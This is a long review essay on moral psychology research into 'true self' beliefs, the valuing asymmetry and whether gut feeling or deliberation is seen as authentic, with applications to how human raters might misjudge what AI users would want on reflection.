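Lawrence Hirschfeld made the broadest objection in the International Cognition & Culture Institute's *Truth and consequences*. He argued that the independent, authentic self is a peculiar convention of a small, wealthy group, and that most people understand themselves through their roles, relationships and commitments to groups. He gave little evidence for this, and a newer study partly contradicts it. *Who Cares More About Having Moral Traits* (2026) compared 67 countries and found that people in more collectivist countries placed more private importance on having moral traits. But the associations were modest, and the questionnaire came from the United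 States and focused on care and fairness, as PsyPost's *How culture and age shape the way people view their own morality* notes.

Still, Hirschfeld's objection exposes a weakness in the experiments. The forced choice defines the surface self as whatever a person learned from society. A woman might believe that her duties to her parents are the most essential part of who she is, and that she learned them from society. Neither answer fits her, because each contradicts one of those beliefs. This might help explain why Colombians and Singaporeans chose the true self less often.

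In the International Cognition & Culture Institute's *Anthropological doubts about the moral “true self”*, Radu Umbres doubted that students could represent their countries. He argued that a student in Tomsk probably understands what a researcher expects much as an American does, while a peasant may not. In the Romanian village where he did his fieldwork, people regarded certain individuals as immoral deep down and avoided them even when they appeared decent. He and Catalina Tesar also asked Romanian peasants to imagine children born to Roma parents and adopted by Romanians. They expected the children to develop the character that the peasants associated with Roma, including a lack of inhibition about stealing. Umbres also cited Nazi antisemites, who took lawful behaviour by Jews to be a disguise.

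In the International Cognition & Culture Institute's *The True Self, Supernatural Agents, and the Problem of Evil*, Victoria Fomina pointed to the *exotiká*, malicious spirits of modern Greek folklore. They occasionally help people, but believers see the help as a trick that hides the spirits' demonic nature. This reverses the reasoning in the American stories, because believers treat the good behavior, not the bad, as superficial.

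*Nina Strohminger's response* says that she and her co-authors had claimed robustness across several cultures, not universality. She accepted Umbres's point about students, but added that research on students does find cultural differences in how they think about the self in general, so finding none for the true self is informative. She thought anecdotes were useful mainly for suggesting experiments. She also allowed that people might hate some groups so much that they see their members as bad to the core, which would be an important limit on the tendency.

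De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people often attribute a bad essence to a category, such as "Arab immigrants", but a good one to an individual member whom they read about by name. That could explain how a prejudiced person might still attribute a good true self to a man called Jafri. This doesn't explain the individual villagers whom Umbres's neighbours thought rotten, so there seem to be real exceptions.

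In the International Cognition & Culture Institute's *“True self” Journal Club General Discussion* (2017), Fomina proposed a narrower account. When people know some of what a person has done, they may give more weight to the good acts in judging what that person is like, without assuming that every stranger is good. This seems closer to what the experiments measured, and it would be consistent with villagers being wary of a newcomer.

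Nobody in the discussion had data from small-scale societies on whether people believe the true self is good. Samuel Veissière mentioned a study among the Vezo of Madagascar, who judged even accidental incest wrong because it would upset the ancestors. The study suggests inner states matter less to some moral judgements there, but it doesn't show how the Vezo think of a person's core. De Freitas and colleagues wanted tests among hunter-gatherers, pastoralists and horticulturalists.

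Research on essentialism gives an indirect reason to expect the belief to be widespread. Essentialist thinking appears early in childhood and in many cultures, so if the true self is one more essence, belief in it should be just as common. But a reviewer of Lee and Feldman's replication noted, in a report published by Peer Community in Registered Reports, that the reviewer's own 2019 article had linked essentialism to the belief that true selves exist without examining whether people think they are good. The reviewer's other work found signs that people assume true selves are good, but it leaves open whether essentialism is the reason.

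### Would a more diverse pool of raters help?

The anthropologists' doubts matter less for AI raters than for humanity as a whole. Paid raters read about strangers on a screen and answer set questions, so they probably resemble online workers and university students more than villagers with little schooling. An objection Dan Sperber raised in the Institute's general discussion also matters less for raters. He argued that people in ordinary life watch for hypocrites because trusting one can be risky, whereas participants in an experiment lose nothing by being generous. If so, the belief might be partly an artefact of the experiments. But a rater who judges what a user would want on reflection usually has nothing to lose either, so the same artefact would appear in raters' judgments.

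Ideas of the good vary across cultures. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* describes a study of 3,902 people in 19 nations that found significant differences in moral concerns. Concern for purity varied most with culture, and was stronger in societies that were less Western, less educated and less wealthy.

Suppose that Ruth's widowed father can no longer manage alone. She has thought hard about it and decided that he should have a flat nearby rather than move in with her, though she feels guilty. A developer asks raters what she would want on reflection. Raters from places where most people expect children to house their parents may think her guilt shows what she really values, while raters from elsewhere may think it is left over from her upbringing. If 70% of the first group and 30% of the second say that she would want her father to move in, replacing a pool drawn entirely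 from the second group with an even mix raises the figure from 30% to 50%, without any new information about Ruth.

Diversity would still be useful, because it would expose the disagreement and bring in raters who know things that others don't. Brent Strickland suggested in the same discussion that liberals and conservatives might disagree about the true self partly because they have met different people, whose lives turned out differently. Raters who have cared for a parent at home may know better how people in Ruth's position come to feel about their choice. Umbres asked how people would judge someone following a moral duty they found incomprehensible, such as a taboo on eating pumpkins on Fridays. A rater who has never heard of the duty might dismiss it as mere custom, while one who grew up with it would at least know that people can care about it deeply.

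But those benefits come from raters knowing more about the person, or from the developer noticing that raters disagree. Raters still tend to treat their own idea of the good as evidence of what someone else would endorse. If the four-country result holds, raters in Bogotá, Singapore and Tomsk would be as ready as raters in Ohio to decide that a man who mistreats minorities doesn't really mean it.

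## When people judge what someone values, does it matter what that person endorses?

Raters might judge such a man differently if they knew what he thought of his own behaviour. In *The ordinary concept of valuing*, Knobe and Roedder (2009) gave participants that information in two stories about a man called Jim.

In one story, Jim lives among people who mostly believe in racial equality, and he agrees with them. But he sometimes feels a pull toward discrimination, sometimes acts on it, and wishes he could stop feeling it. In the other story, Jim lives in an extremely racist culture and shares its view that he ought to favour his own race. He sometimes feels a pull toward equality, sometimes acts on it, and wishes he could stop feeling that.

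Neither version of Jim endorses his urge. If valuing something requires desiring to desire it, as Lewis thought, or judging it to be good, as Watson thought, then neither urge is one of Jim's values. Participants tended to agree that the egalitarian Jim did not value discrimination, but to say that the racist Jim did value equality. This is the valuing asymmetry, in which observers are more likely to count a rejected urge as a value if they think the urge is good.

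The two stories are well matched because each Jim believes what most people around him believe. A participant who dismisses the racist's belief as something he learned from society should therefore dismiss the egalitarian's too.

In *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, Newman and colleagues repeated the study with 54 students, each of whom read about one version of Jim. The students rated their agreement with the statement "Despite his conscious beliefs, Jim actually values racial equality" (or "racial discrimination"). They then rated whether his true self, his feelings and his beliefs were drawing him toward that value. The scale ran from 1 ("strongly agree") to 9 ("strongly disagree").

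| Statement | Pull toward equality | Pull toward discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Jim actually values it | 4.41 | 6.63 |
| His true self draws him to it | 4.07 | 5.63 |
| His feelings draw him to it | 3.93 | 4.22 |
| His beliefs draw him to it | 6.33 | 6.59 |

The gap in the first row is large, at about 1.1 standard deviations. The last two rows show no significant difference between the stories, and they suggest that participants understood in both that the pull came from Jim's feelings and that his beliefs opposed it.

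Still, 4.41 is only just on the agreeing side of the midpoint, so on average participants were close to undecided about whether the racist Jim valued equality. They were fairly sure that the egalitarian Jim didn't value discrimination. They also answered only about the pull, so some may have thought that the racist Jim valued both equality and the advancement of his own race. And nobody asked them what Jim would endorse after more thought, so a participant could have known that he rejected the pull and still called it a value.

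### Reading between the lines

Knobe and Roedder also gave the same story to two different groups of people. *Lovers of the Good* (Kauppinen, 2006), a reply to an early draft of their paper, describes this version. Susan grew up religious but became an atheist in college. She now thinks premarital sex is acceptable and wants to have it with her future husband, but the idea makes her feel guilty, and she wishes it didn't. Members of a Mormon Bible study group, who thought it good to refrain from premarital sex, said that Susan valued refraining. People in a Manhattan park, who saw nothing especially good in refraining, did not.

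Knobe and Roedder suggested that goodness is part of the ordinary concept of valuing. On their view, when people apply the word "values", they weigh several things, including what a person believes, what moves her, what she feels guilty about and whether the object really is good. Kauppinen accepted the results but thought the concept was purely psychological. He argued that people were following a principle of charity, which the philosopher Donald Davidson had made famous. To make sense of other people, we assume as far as we can that they are consistent, mostly believe truths and love what is good.

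These stories leave out a lot, which gives readers room to interpret the characters charitably. Kauppinen compared the racist character, whom the early draft called George, to Huckleberry Finn. Huck grew up believing that slaves were property, but could not bring himself to turn in a runaway slave who had become his friend. A reader can easily imagine that George has had similar experiences and is starting to doubt what he learned as a child. It is much harder to imagine what an egalitarian might have experienced that would reveal the merits of discrimination, so his racist feelings look like a malfunction. On this account, participants imagine the two men as having different psychologies, even though the stories describe their psychologies as the same.

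If "values" is partly a moral word, a developer might remove the asymmetry by asking raters a question that avoids the word. But if raters are filling in facts about the person, they will probably do so whatever the wording.

The table above gives some evidence against the simplest version of charity, in which participants doubt that the racist Jim really believes in discrimination. But Kauppinen's account also covers attitudes that nobody measured. He proposed asking, for example, whether George would feel bad if he saw a person of any race in serious pain. He also defended charity as sound practice, since almost anyone you meet knows that it's wrong to kick a man who is lying on the ground. He may be right that observers who assume such things are usually correct. That defence is weaker for Susan, because the Mormons and the Manhattan park-goers could both be charitable and still reach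 opposite conclusions about her.

### How much does the true self explain?

Newman and colleagues proposed a third explanation, that people call something a value when they think it belongs to the person's true self. On this account, the belief that the true self is good produces the valuing asymmetry. They tested this with mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third.

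Let $X$ be the story a participant read, $M$ the rating of Jim's true self, and $Y$ the rating of what he values. The analysis fits two equations:

$$M = i_1 + aX + e_1$$
$$Y = i_2 + c'X + bM + e_2$$

Here $a$ is the effect of the story on the true-self rating. The coefficient $b$ measures how valuing ratings differ between people who read the same story but rated the true self differently. The product $ab$ is the "indirect" effect, the part of the difference that runs through the true self, and $c'$ is the part left over. The $i$ terms are constants and the $e$ terms are random error. (Newman and colleagues included the ratings of Jim's feelings and beliefs as further mediators, but neither carried a reliable share of the effect.)

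For Jim, the total valuing asymmetry was 2.22 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the indirect effect ran from 0.12 to 1.64 points, ignoring the sign. So the true self might account for anywhere from 5% to 74% of the asymmetry.

A deeper problem with treating this as evidence of cause is that $b$ is only a correlation. The researchers assigned the stories at random, so they can be confident that the story affected both ratings, but they did not assign beliefs about the true self. Participants rated what Jim valued before they rated his true self, so they may have decided that he valued equality and then given a matching answer about his true self. Or their approval of equality may have raised both ratings separately. Either process could produce the same numbers. The method came from work by Sripada and Konrath on when people call an action intentional. *Deep Trouble for the Deep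 Self* (Rose, Livengood and colleagues, 2011) criticised the account that this work supported.

In the second experiment, on happiness, 161 participants read about people who felt good nearly every day and were highly satisfied with their lives. Some lived well, such as Maria, a devoted mother, while others lived badly, such as another Maria, who chased celebrities and neglected her old friends, or a nurse who poisoned patients. Participants rated the good people happier (6.25 against 5.21 on a seven-point scale). They were also more likely to say that the bad ones felt very differently about their lives "deep down" (5.35 against 3.93).

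In this experiment, the data fit a chain in which moral judgements affect beliefs about the true self, which then affect judgements of happiness, but not a chain with the first two steps reversed. This is useful, but it can't rule out that people first decide whether Maria is happy. The question about how she feels deep down is also very close to the question about happiness, so we should expect the answers to be related. And these cases don't mirror each other the way the two Jims do. A person who spends almost every night drinking with people she hopes to impress might well be less happy than she appears, whatever one thinks of her morals.

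The third experiment used the assassin John and a similar story about a robber. On a nine-point scale, 139 participants rated John's weakness of will at 5.73 when he broke his resolution by killing or stealing, and 2.74 when he broke it by refraining. Beliefs about the true self made a small but statistically reliable contribution, accounting for between 0.03 and 0.44 points of this three-point gap, or at most about 15%.

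The true-self ratings fit poorly with the idea that people think everyone is good deep down. Participants agreed more that John had gone against his true self when he killed or stole (3.42) than when he refrained (2.67), but both averages were on the disagreeing side of the scale. Most participants apparently did not think that killing for money went against a professional assassin's true self, even when he had just resolved to stop.

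### Telling people that someone is evil

Mediation is weak evidence of cause, so in their fifth experiment Newman and colleagues changed beliefs about the true self directly. They told 570 participants about a man called John, saying to some that "deep down in his very essence" he was fundamentally good and to others that he was fundamentally evil. Each participant then read one of the stories from the earlier experiments, presented as an episode from a confused period in John's twenties.

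Across all the stories, the description had the predicted effect ($p = 0.003$). Participants who thought John was evil gave higher ratings of valuing, happiness, weakness of will and blame, by about 0.29 standard deviations on average. The table shows the effect for each judgement, also in standard deviations (Cohen's $d$).

| What participants judged | Effect of an evil true self |
|---|---|
| Whether he was happy while living badly | 0.53 |
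| How much blame he deserved for an impulsive bad act | 0.35 |
| Whether he was weak-willed when he failed to do wrong | 0.16 |
| Whether he valued discrimination when he had an unwanted urge toward it | 0.10 |

This is better evidence of cause than any mediation analysis. It also counts against the suggestion that people avoid calling a bad person "happy" because they don't want to seem to approve of him. If that were the reason, they should have been most reluctant to call the evil John happy, but they rated him happier than the good John.

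The experiment adds very little evidence about valuing, though. If participants were spread evenly across the conditions, only about 140 judged what John valued, and an observed effect of 0.10 in a group that size could easily be due to chance. The four effects did not differ significantly from one another, so the true effect on valuing might be as large as the average of the four. But it is unlikely to be close to the 1.1 standard deviations that separated the two Jims.

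Newman and colleagues suggested that participants may still see some good in a man they have been told is evil, as audiences do in Darth Vader. But participants' ratings of John's true self differed by almost four points out of seven between the two descriptions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The story also said that John rejected his urge to discriminate, and participants may have given that more weight than his essence. The experiment can't settle this, because it had no version in which he approved of the urge.

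The descriptions of John also differed in more than his true self. For example, participants learned that the evil John never felt remorse about this period of his life, while the good John felt a great deal. Remorse is a sign of what a person endorses, and people commonly blame someone less for an act he regrets. So part of the effect on blame may have come from what John later thought of his behaviour.

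### Do observers assume that good impulses are welcome?

Endorsement could matter even when observers aren't told what a person endorses, because they might guess. Pizarro, Uhlmann and Salovey (2003), in *Asymmetry in Judgments of Moral Blame and Praise*, proposed that people assume others welcome their good impulses and would rather be without their bad ones, and used this idea to explain an asymmetry in blame and praise. In their first experiment, 189 Yale students blamed a person less for a bad act, such as walking out on a restaurant bill, if an uncontrollable impulse had caused it. But they praised impulsive good acts about as much as deliberate ones.

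If Pizarro and colleagues are right, people excuse a man who smashes a car window in a rage because they think he didn't want to feel that rage. They also give full credit to a man who impulsively gives his only jacket to a homeless person because they think he is glad to feel sympathy.

Their second experiment tested this by telling 47 students that the person would rather not have had the impulse. This information lowered praise for good acts as well as blame for bad ones. So what someone endorses does affect how others judge him, at least when they decide how much credit he deserves. (Pizarro and colleagues noted that some participants may have read the statement as regret after the act.)

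In the third experiment, 37 students guessed whether each person wanted to have his impulse. On a scale where 9 meant that he really did, the average was 6.8 for people who acted on good impulses and 4.8 for people who acted on bad ones. The asymmetry in blame and praise was no longer significant once the analysis took these guesses into account. But 4.8 is almost exactly neutral, so the students didn't clearly think that people reject their bad impulses. They seem to have assumed that people approve of their good impulses, but made no such assumption about bad ones.

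Newman and colleagues compared this explanation with their own in their fourth experiment. They gave 327 adults similar stories and asked how far each act reflected the person's true self and how much he had wanted the impulse. Higher numbers in this table mean "more" on each question, and the bottom row gives the result of a test of whether acting on impulse affected ratings of good and bad acts differently.

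| Act | Blame or praise | Reflected true self | Wanted the impulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, deliberate | 7.93 | 7.11 | 6.18 |
| Bad, impulsive | 7.24 | 6.11 | 4.81 |
| Good, deliberate | 6.96 | 7.18 | 6.76 |
| Good, impulsive | 6.66 | 7.14 | 5.53 |
| $p$ for the asymmetry | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.72 |

The last column shows that participants thought people who acted on impulse had wanted the impulse less, by about the same amount for bad acts (1.37) as for good ones (1.23). True-self ratings, however, dropped by a full point for bad acts and hardly at all for good ones. Mediation analysis supported the true self over assumed second-order desires as the explanation.

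This is a problem for Pizarro and colleagues' account, but it doesn't refute it. The asymmetry in blame and praise was only marginal ($p = 0.08$), so the experiment compared two explanations of an effect that it had barely reproduced. As Pizarro and colleagues would expect, participants still thought that people wanted good impulses somewhat more than bad ones (5.53 against 4.81 for impulsive acts), but the difference was about as large for deliberate acts.

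The two teams also measured second-order desires differently. Newman and colleagues asked only whether the person wanted to have the impulse. Pizarro and colleagues averaged the answers to three questions, including how much the person "really" wanted to do what he did. That question is about wanting the act, and it may be closer to measuring beliefs about the true self than about second-order desires. It might have produced some of the asymmetry they found in people's guesses.

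Whoever is right about blame, guesses about endorsement can't easily explain participants' judgments of the two Jims. Both stories state that Jim wishes he didn't feel the pull, so participants had no need to guess. The explanation would work only if they didn't believe the story about the racist Jim's wishes, or thought he had a further, underlying wish. That would bring it close to Kauppinen's idea of charity.

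### Sandra's three conflicts

In 2024 Joshua Knobe went further and argued that what a person endorses isn't what drives these intuitions at all. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, makes the case with three versions of a woman called Sandra:

- **Addiction.** Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people feel that the craving is not part of her true self.
- **The reverse.** Sandra has a visceral aversion to heroin and wishes she didn't, because her friends use it and she wants to fit in. Knobe expects few people to feel that the aversion is foreign to her.
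- **University subjects.** Sandra strongly wants to study subject A and stays up at night reading about it, but whenever she reflects, she concludes that she should study B. She wishes she could stop wanting A. Knobe thinks most people will see the desire for A as coming from her true self.

Sandra rejects one of her own desires in all three cases. Philosophers had usually cited that rejection to explain the addiction case, but the same explanation fails for the aversion case. Knobe concludes that we exclude the craving because we think heroin is bad. He speculates that philosophers overlooked this because the desires people reject are usually bad, so both explanations normally lead to the same judgment.

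Some data support the general claim that people think bad desires belong less to the true self. In one experiment from *Addiction, Identity, Morality*, participants read about a man whose character changed after he took a drug. They thought he was much further from his true self when the drug made him morally worse than when it made him better, whether the drug itself was good or bad. The paper notes that other theories might explain its results. The two Jim cases also have roughly the same structure as Sandra's addiction and its reverse.

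The case of the university subjects differs from the others in that Knobe cites no study of it and writes only "If you are like most people". Yet his argument depends on this case the most, because it is the only one meant to show how endorsement affects people's judgments when neither desire is better than the other.

The nearest evidence comes from the study of men with conflicting attitudes to homosexuality. Faraci and Shoemaker's *Good Selves, True Selves* reports more detailed figures for that study. At least two-thirds of both liberals and conservatives included the man's feelings in his true self, either alone or together with his beliefs, whichever man they read about. That fits Knobe's prediction about subject A, though most participants presumably did have moral opinions about homosexuality.

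The details of the stories may also influence people's judgments. Sandra spends her nights reading and writing about subject A, which is good evidence that it matters to her, but the story gives no reason for her preference for B. Many readers will probably imagine a parent who wants her to be a lawyer. In the reverse case, she wants to lose her aversion only to fit in with her friends. Someone who thinks endorsement matters could reply that Sandra endorses having friends but has never endorsed heroin.

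Even if everyone shared Knobe's intuitions, the conclusion would be too strong. Comparing the addict with the woman who dislikes heroin shows that goodness matters when endorsement stays the same, but it can't show that endorsement doesn't matter, because Sandra rejects her desire in both cases. To test whether endorsement matters, researchers would need to vary it and keep the desire the same, for instance by comparing the unwilling Sandra with one who is delighted to crave heroin, like Frankfurt's willing addict. If people thought the craving belonged more to the delighted Sandra, endorsement would matter too. The comparison between the two Jims has the same gap, since neither Jim approves of his pull. The second experiment by Pizarro and colleagues varied endorsement and found an effect, but on praise and blame rather than on judgments about the true self or what someone values.

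### A racist who means it

Faraci and Shoemaker used a fictional character who does endorse his bad behaviour to study whether people excuse moral ignorance that comes from a bad upbringing. Tom is a proud racist who believes he has a moral obligation to humiliate people who aren't white. In some versions he learned these beliefs growing up on an isolated island. In others he grew up in New Orleans, learned to respect everyone equally, and chose racism as an adult. When Tom sees a black man who has fallen in the street, he either spits on him, in keeping with his beliefs, or goes against them and helps him up.

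In the latest of these studies, 307 people each read one version. They blamed Tom less for spitting if he had grown up on the island (5.5 out of 7, against 6.6), but did not praise him less for helping (4.9, against 4.3). The island upbringing also made the spitting, but not the helping, seem less expressive of his true self. Mediation analysis linked these true-self ratings to the ratings of blame and praise, with the same weakness as before.

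This supports part of Newman and colleagues' account. It is also a striking result about endorsement. The Tom from the island fully embraces his racism and acts on it with no sign of inner conflict, yet participants thought the spitting expressed his true self less than it did for the Tom from New Orleans, who endorsed the same beliefs.

Other results from the study limit the account. Participants thought spitting expressed the New Orleans Tom's true self much more than helping did. If people always looked for the good in someone's true self, one would expect the reverse. Faraci and Shoemaker conclude that people don't typically treat good actions as more expressive of the true self than bad ones, and do so only in some contexts.

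But the two cases differ in more than the morality of the act. Tom follows his beliefs when he spits, but goes against both his beliefs and his usual behaviour when he helps. So the result may show that observers give weight to what a person endorses, or at least to what he normally does. Newman and colleagues could accept that, since they claimed only that people favour the good "all else being equal".

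Faraci and Shoemaker prefer the account that people give others the benefit of the doubt. When something outside a person's control, such as a sudden rage or a racist upbringing, could partly explain a bad act, observers use it to separate the act from the person. Otherwise, they hold the act against the person. This account fits the fourth experiment by Newman and colleagues, where participants thought deliberate bad acts reflected the true self about as much as good acts did, and only impulsive bad acts reflected it less. It fits the case of the egalitarian Jim less well. His culture can't explain his pull toward discrimination, so the account works only if the feeling itself counts as something outside him.

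Knobe helped design and fund the study of Tom, and he is an author of most of the other work on valuing described here. To avoid designing stories to suit their theory, Newman and colleagues reused stories that other researchers had written for other purposes. But the Jim stories were Knobe's own, and a large replication of the valuing asymmetry by researchers with no stake in it would be reassuring.

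Faraci and Shoemaker also point out that participants lost nothing by being this generous. None of them was the man Tom spat on, and Faraci and Shoemaker suspect they would have been less forgiving if they had imagined themselves in his place. A rater judging Ruth also loses nothing by being generous, and has an easy excuse for her, since someone built the feed on her phone to hold her attention. If people treat her as they treated the Tom from the island, a rater who disapproves of late-night scrolling may blame the feed even after reading that she has thought it over and wants to keep her hour.

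## Do people take gut feeling or deliberation as the sign of an authentic preference?

A rater who has read that Ruth thought about her evenings must still decide how much weight to give her thinking. Watson looked for a person's values in what she would say in a cool moment, and Yudkowsky in what she would wish if she knew more and "thought faster". Both assume that deliberation brings a person closer to her real values. If Ruth believes that her gut feelings reflect who she is better than her deliberation does, an AI's prediction of what she would want after a week's thought may seem to her to describe someone else. Raters who share her belief may report her first impulse when the developer wanted her considered judgment.

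### Everyday choices

In *Deciding to be Authentic*, Oktar and Lombrozo proposed that people recommend intuition for decisions where they think authenticity matters. They give the example of Charles Darwin, who listed his reasons for and against marrying, including "less money for books" as a reason against. They point out that the list seems comic to many modern readers, who would find such a list sensible if Darwin had been choosing a stock portfolio.

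In their first experiment, 654 participants recommended intuition for some kinds of decision and deliberation for others. In the second, 555 participants judged people who had chosen in one way or the other. How authentic the chooser seemed varied across the kinds of decision in the same pattern as the recommendations. How committed the chooser seemed did not. This counts against a rival explanation, that people recommend intuition because it signals commitment. (Darwin's future wife might have felt safer with a declaration of love than with a cost-benefit analysis he could revise.)

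In the last two experiments, with 177 and 526 participants, Oktar and Lombrozo varied how important it was for a decision to be authentic. This changed how strongly participants recommended intuition and endorsed taking advice from human experts or algorithms. So a user's willingness to accept a machine's view of what she would want may depend on more than whether that view is accurate. Oktar and Lombrozo mention an argument by the philosopher L. A. Paul that helps explain why. Someone who relies on experts to decide whether to have a child might learn which choice is best without understanding why it is best for her.

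These experiments mostly concern how people *should* decide, which is slightly different from what reveals their preferences. Research by Sam Maglio and Taly Reich, described in Live Science's *When You Go with Your Gut, You Feel Like You*, is closer to the second question. It found that people who relied more on gut feeling felt more strongly that their choice reflected their true self. Part of the reason may be that gut choices are easy. Texas A&M Stories' *Who are you, really?* (2026) reports research suggesting that people's sense of a true self depends on how natural and effortless an experience feels. Long deliberation is rarely effortless, but the conclusions people reach that way are still their own.

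People also differ in how much they trust reason. In *True to which self?*, Kokkoris, Hoelzl and Alos-Ferrer (2019) found that the more people generally relied on reason over feelings, the more satisfied they were with resisting a temptation. The paper reports two pilot studies and nine main studies, with 3,264 participants in total. Ruth might therefore feel pleased after putting down her phone, while another user with the same second-order desire does the same and feels deprived. An app that asked them the next morning how satisfied they were could easily infer that only Ruth had wanted to stop.

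### When the head and the gut disagree

*The Head, Heart, and Soul*, a 2025 preprint later published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, directly tested whether people take gut feeling or deliberation as the sign of an authentic preference. It reports four experiments with 3,399 American adults. *Supplemental Online Materials (SOM) for The Head, Heart, and Soul* gives the detailed figures and describes several further studies.

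The 1,199 participants in Study 1 considered cases in which a person's gut favoured an act and their head opposed it, or the reverse. The person was either the participant or someone else. Some acts were harmless, such as buying a sandwich, and others were bad, such as stealing one. Participants rated whether the person truly preferred to do the act, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no true preference either way.

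| Comparison | Average ratings | Difference in standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Gut favours the act, or head favours it | 3.44, 3.18 | 0.18 (0.06 to 0.29) |
| Act is harmless, or act is bad | 3.98, 2.63 | 0.91 (0.79 to 1.03) |

Participants gave gut feeling slightly more weight than deliberation, but whether the act was bad had an effect about five times as large. The small preference for gut feeling is also uncertain, because it appeared when the story mentioned deliberation first (0.29 standard deviations) and nearly vanished when the story mentioned gut feeling first (0.06, with an interval that includes zero). Participants may partly have been favouring whatever they had read last.

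The researchers also asked what revealed the person's true preference. When the head favoured stealing the sandwich, 40% of participants credited the gut and 15% the head. When the gut favoured it, 25% credited the gut and 37% the head. Most of the others said that not stealing was simply the right thing to do. Participants tended to credit whichever process opposed the bad act, and they did the same when the act was recommending a harmful product or switching to an unethical supplier.

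This reversal is less striking than it looks, because participants answered the question about the person's true preference first. Anyone who had already decided that the person didn't really want to steal could hardly then credit the process that favoured stealing. The large effect of badness can also be explained without bias. Most people don't want to steal sandwiches, and an observer who knows that has a reason to doubt that this person does, whatever his gut favours. Participants distinguished even more sharply between bad and harmless acts when they imagined themselves in the story (1.15 standard deviations, against 0.67 for other people). This could be self-flattery, or they could simply have known that they don't steal.

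### Observers who disagree about what is good

Political issues help separate moralising from ordinary knowledge of what people want, because observers disagree about which option is the bad one. In Study 2, the researchers described to some participants people torn between head and gut over abortion, immigration, climate change or gun control. For other participants, they described conflicts with no moral content, such as whether to get a cat or a dog, or whether to choose a window or an aisle seat.

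On a scale from 1 (the Republican option) to 7 (the Democratic one), Democrats placed the conflicted person's true preference at 4.22 and Republicans at 3.86. This difference of 0.20 standard deviations is far smaller than the 0.91 in Study 1, which suggests that much of the earlier effect came from things observers agree on. Gut feeling influenced judgments more for the neutral choices than for the political ones. Study 1 found no such difference between harmless and bad acts, so this result needs replication.

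A supplemental study with 409 participants shows the reversal more clearly because it used mirrored cases. In one pair, Matt's gut feeling favored being pro-life and his long deliberation favored being pro-choice, and the second version swapped the two. Other pairs covered global warming, monogamy and patriotism. Participants said what each character should rely on to find out their true preference.

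| Participants | Gut favours the liberal option | Gut favours the conservative option |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 56% gut, 35% head | 35% gut, 56% head |
| Conservatives | 32% gut, 59% head | 62% gut, 31% head |

The percentages almost exactly swap between the two columns. If people had a settled view about which process reveals a preference, each row would show roughly the same percentages in both. The pattern resembles the valuing asymmetry that Newman and colleagues studied, except that here observers can cite a mental process that seems to justify their answer.

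In Ruth's case, a rater who disapproves of late-night scrolling might cite her Sunday reflection if she concluded then that she wanted to stop. If she concluded that she wanted to keep the hour, the same rater might instead cite the guilt she feels at one in the morning.

For morally neutral choices, the evidence supports a mild tendency to see gut feeling as more authentic, which varies with the kind of decision and the person judging. A developer could reasonably worry that users will find a considered answer about holidays or furniture a little less like them. On moral questions, observers don't consistently favor either process, and which one they treat as authentic depends largely on their own view of the right answer. Telling raters that a user has deliberated is therefore not enough to make them treat the user's conclusion as authentic. Observers in these studies were never told to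 count only what the person had concluded after thinking, so a firm instruction to do so might help.

In another supplemental study, 1,004 people did a task similar to a paid rater's. The researchers told them they were helping to code interviews about abortion. When the speaker's gut favoured one side and her head the other, pro-choice participants rated her true preference as 0.4 to 0.5 points more pro-choice on a seven-point scale than pro-life participants did. When she simply stated a position, participants' own views made no detectable difference to their ratings. This is encouraging for methods that ask people what they think, at least when they have made up their minds, but less so for extrapolation, which developers want mostly for cases where someone is torn or hasn't thought about the question.

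Participants were also more likely to write the speaker a note arguing for their own view when she was torn in this way (19%) than when she had stated a position (11%). They may have felt that she already agreed with them deep down. A simpler explanation is that undecided people are easier to persuade.

The evidence is mixed on whether observers need the language of heads and guts to read their own views into someone. In the abortion interviews, the effect disappeared when the speaker said that her head and gut disagreed but not which side each was on. In a study from August 2020, however, Trump supporters thought a conflicted voter truly preferred Trump, and Biden supporters leaned towards Biden, even when they read only that "part of him" favoured each candidate. Participants' answers were more extreme when the story assigned one candidate to his gut and the other to his head, perhaps because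 this gave them a reason to be confident.

### The part played by a good true self

Observers might read their own politics into others simply because they assume that most people agree with them. People assume this on many topics, and in Study 2 participants' guesses were only slightly closer to their own preferences on political issues than on pets and aeroplane seats. Study 3 was designed to separate this projection from belief in a good true self. Participants predicted whether a conflicted voter would choose Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and rated how similar the voter was to them and how good the voter's true self was.

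The better participants thought the voter's true self was, the closer their prediction was to their own choice, even after the analysis controlled for similarity. In separate analyses, the link was clear among Harris supporters but fell just short of statistical significance among Trump supporters ($p = 0.06$). The direction of causation is also uncertain, since people may think better of a voter they expect to vote their way.

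Study 4 dealt with that problem by telling roughly 800 participants that the true self of someone conflicted about abortion was either fundamentally good or bad. Participants' guesses about the person's preference were on average 2.13 points from their own position if the true self was good and 2.75 if it was bad, a difference of 0.32 standard deviations. Whether the person's gut feeling favoured the pro-choice or the pro-life side made no difference. Guesses about the good person were 0.24 points more pro-choice for each point more pro-choice the participant was, while guesses about the bad person did not detectably vary with the participant's position.

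This is considerably stronger evidence than the fifth experiment by Newman and colleagues, in which a similar description hardly changed what people thought John valued. But it only shows what observers infer when they have been told that someone is good, and that inference is reasonable. A participant who believes that abortion is wrong has some reason to expect a fundamentally good person to agree. The mistake is to assume that someone's character is good without knowing anything about it, and Study 4 wasn't designed to detect that.

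Participants were also more likely to think the conflicted person had any true preference when the true self was described as good (66%, against 51%). This could matter to a developer, because observers who think well of a user may be less inclined to conclude that she hasn't made up her mind, even when that is correct.

### Do observers know that they are moralising?

In Supplemental Study S1B, researchers asked 200 people what best reveals someone's authentic preference in a decision about right and wrong, such as whether to steal or to cheat on a spouse. Of these, 56% chose gut instinct, 30% chose careful thought, and only 11.5% chose "whatever is 'good' or 'right'". The answers were about the same whether people imagined themselves or someone else. Yet in the other experiments, participants' judgments depended heavily on what they thought was good.

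In a study of Covid vaccination, 406 participants predicted whether Chris, whose gut and head disagreed about getting vaccinated, would do so. Those who had accepted the vaccine themselves, or planned to, rated him 1.08 points out of seven more likely to get it than those who refused it did, whether his gut or his head favoured it. When participants explained their predictions, 32% wrote that the gut is the better guide and 23% that deliberation is. Only 12% appealed to norms, and the study's example of such an answer is that most people are vaccinated, which isn't really a moral reason.

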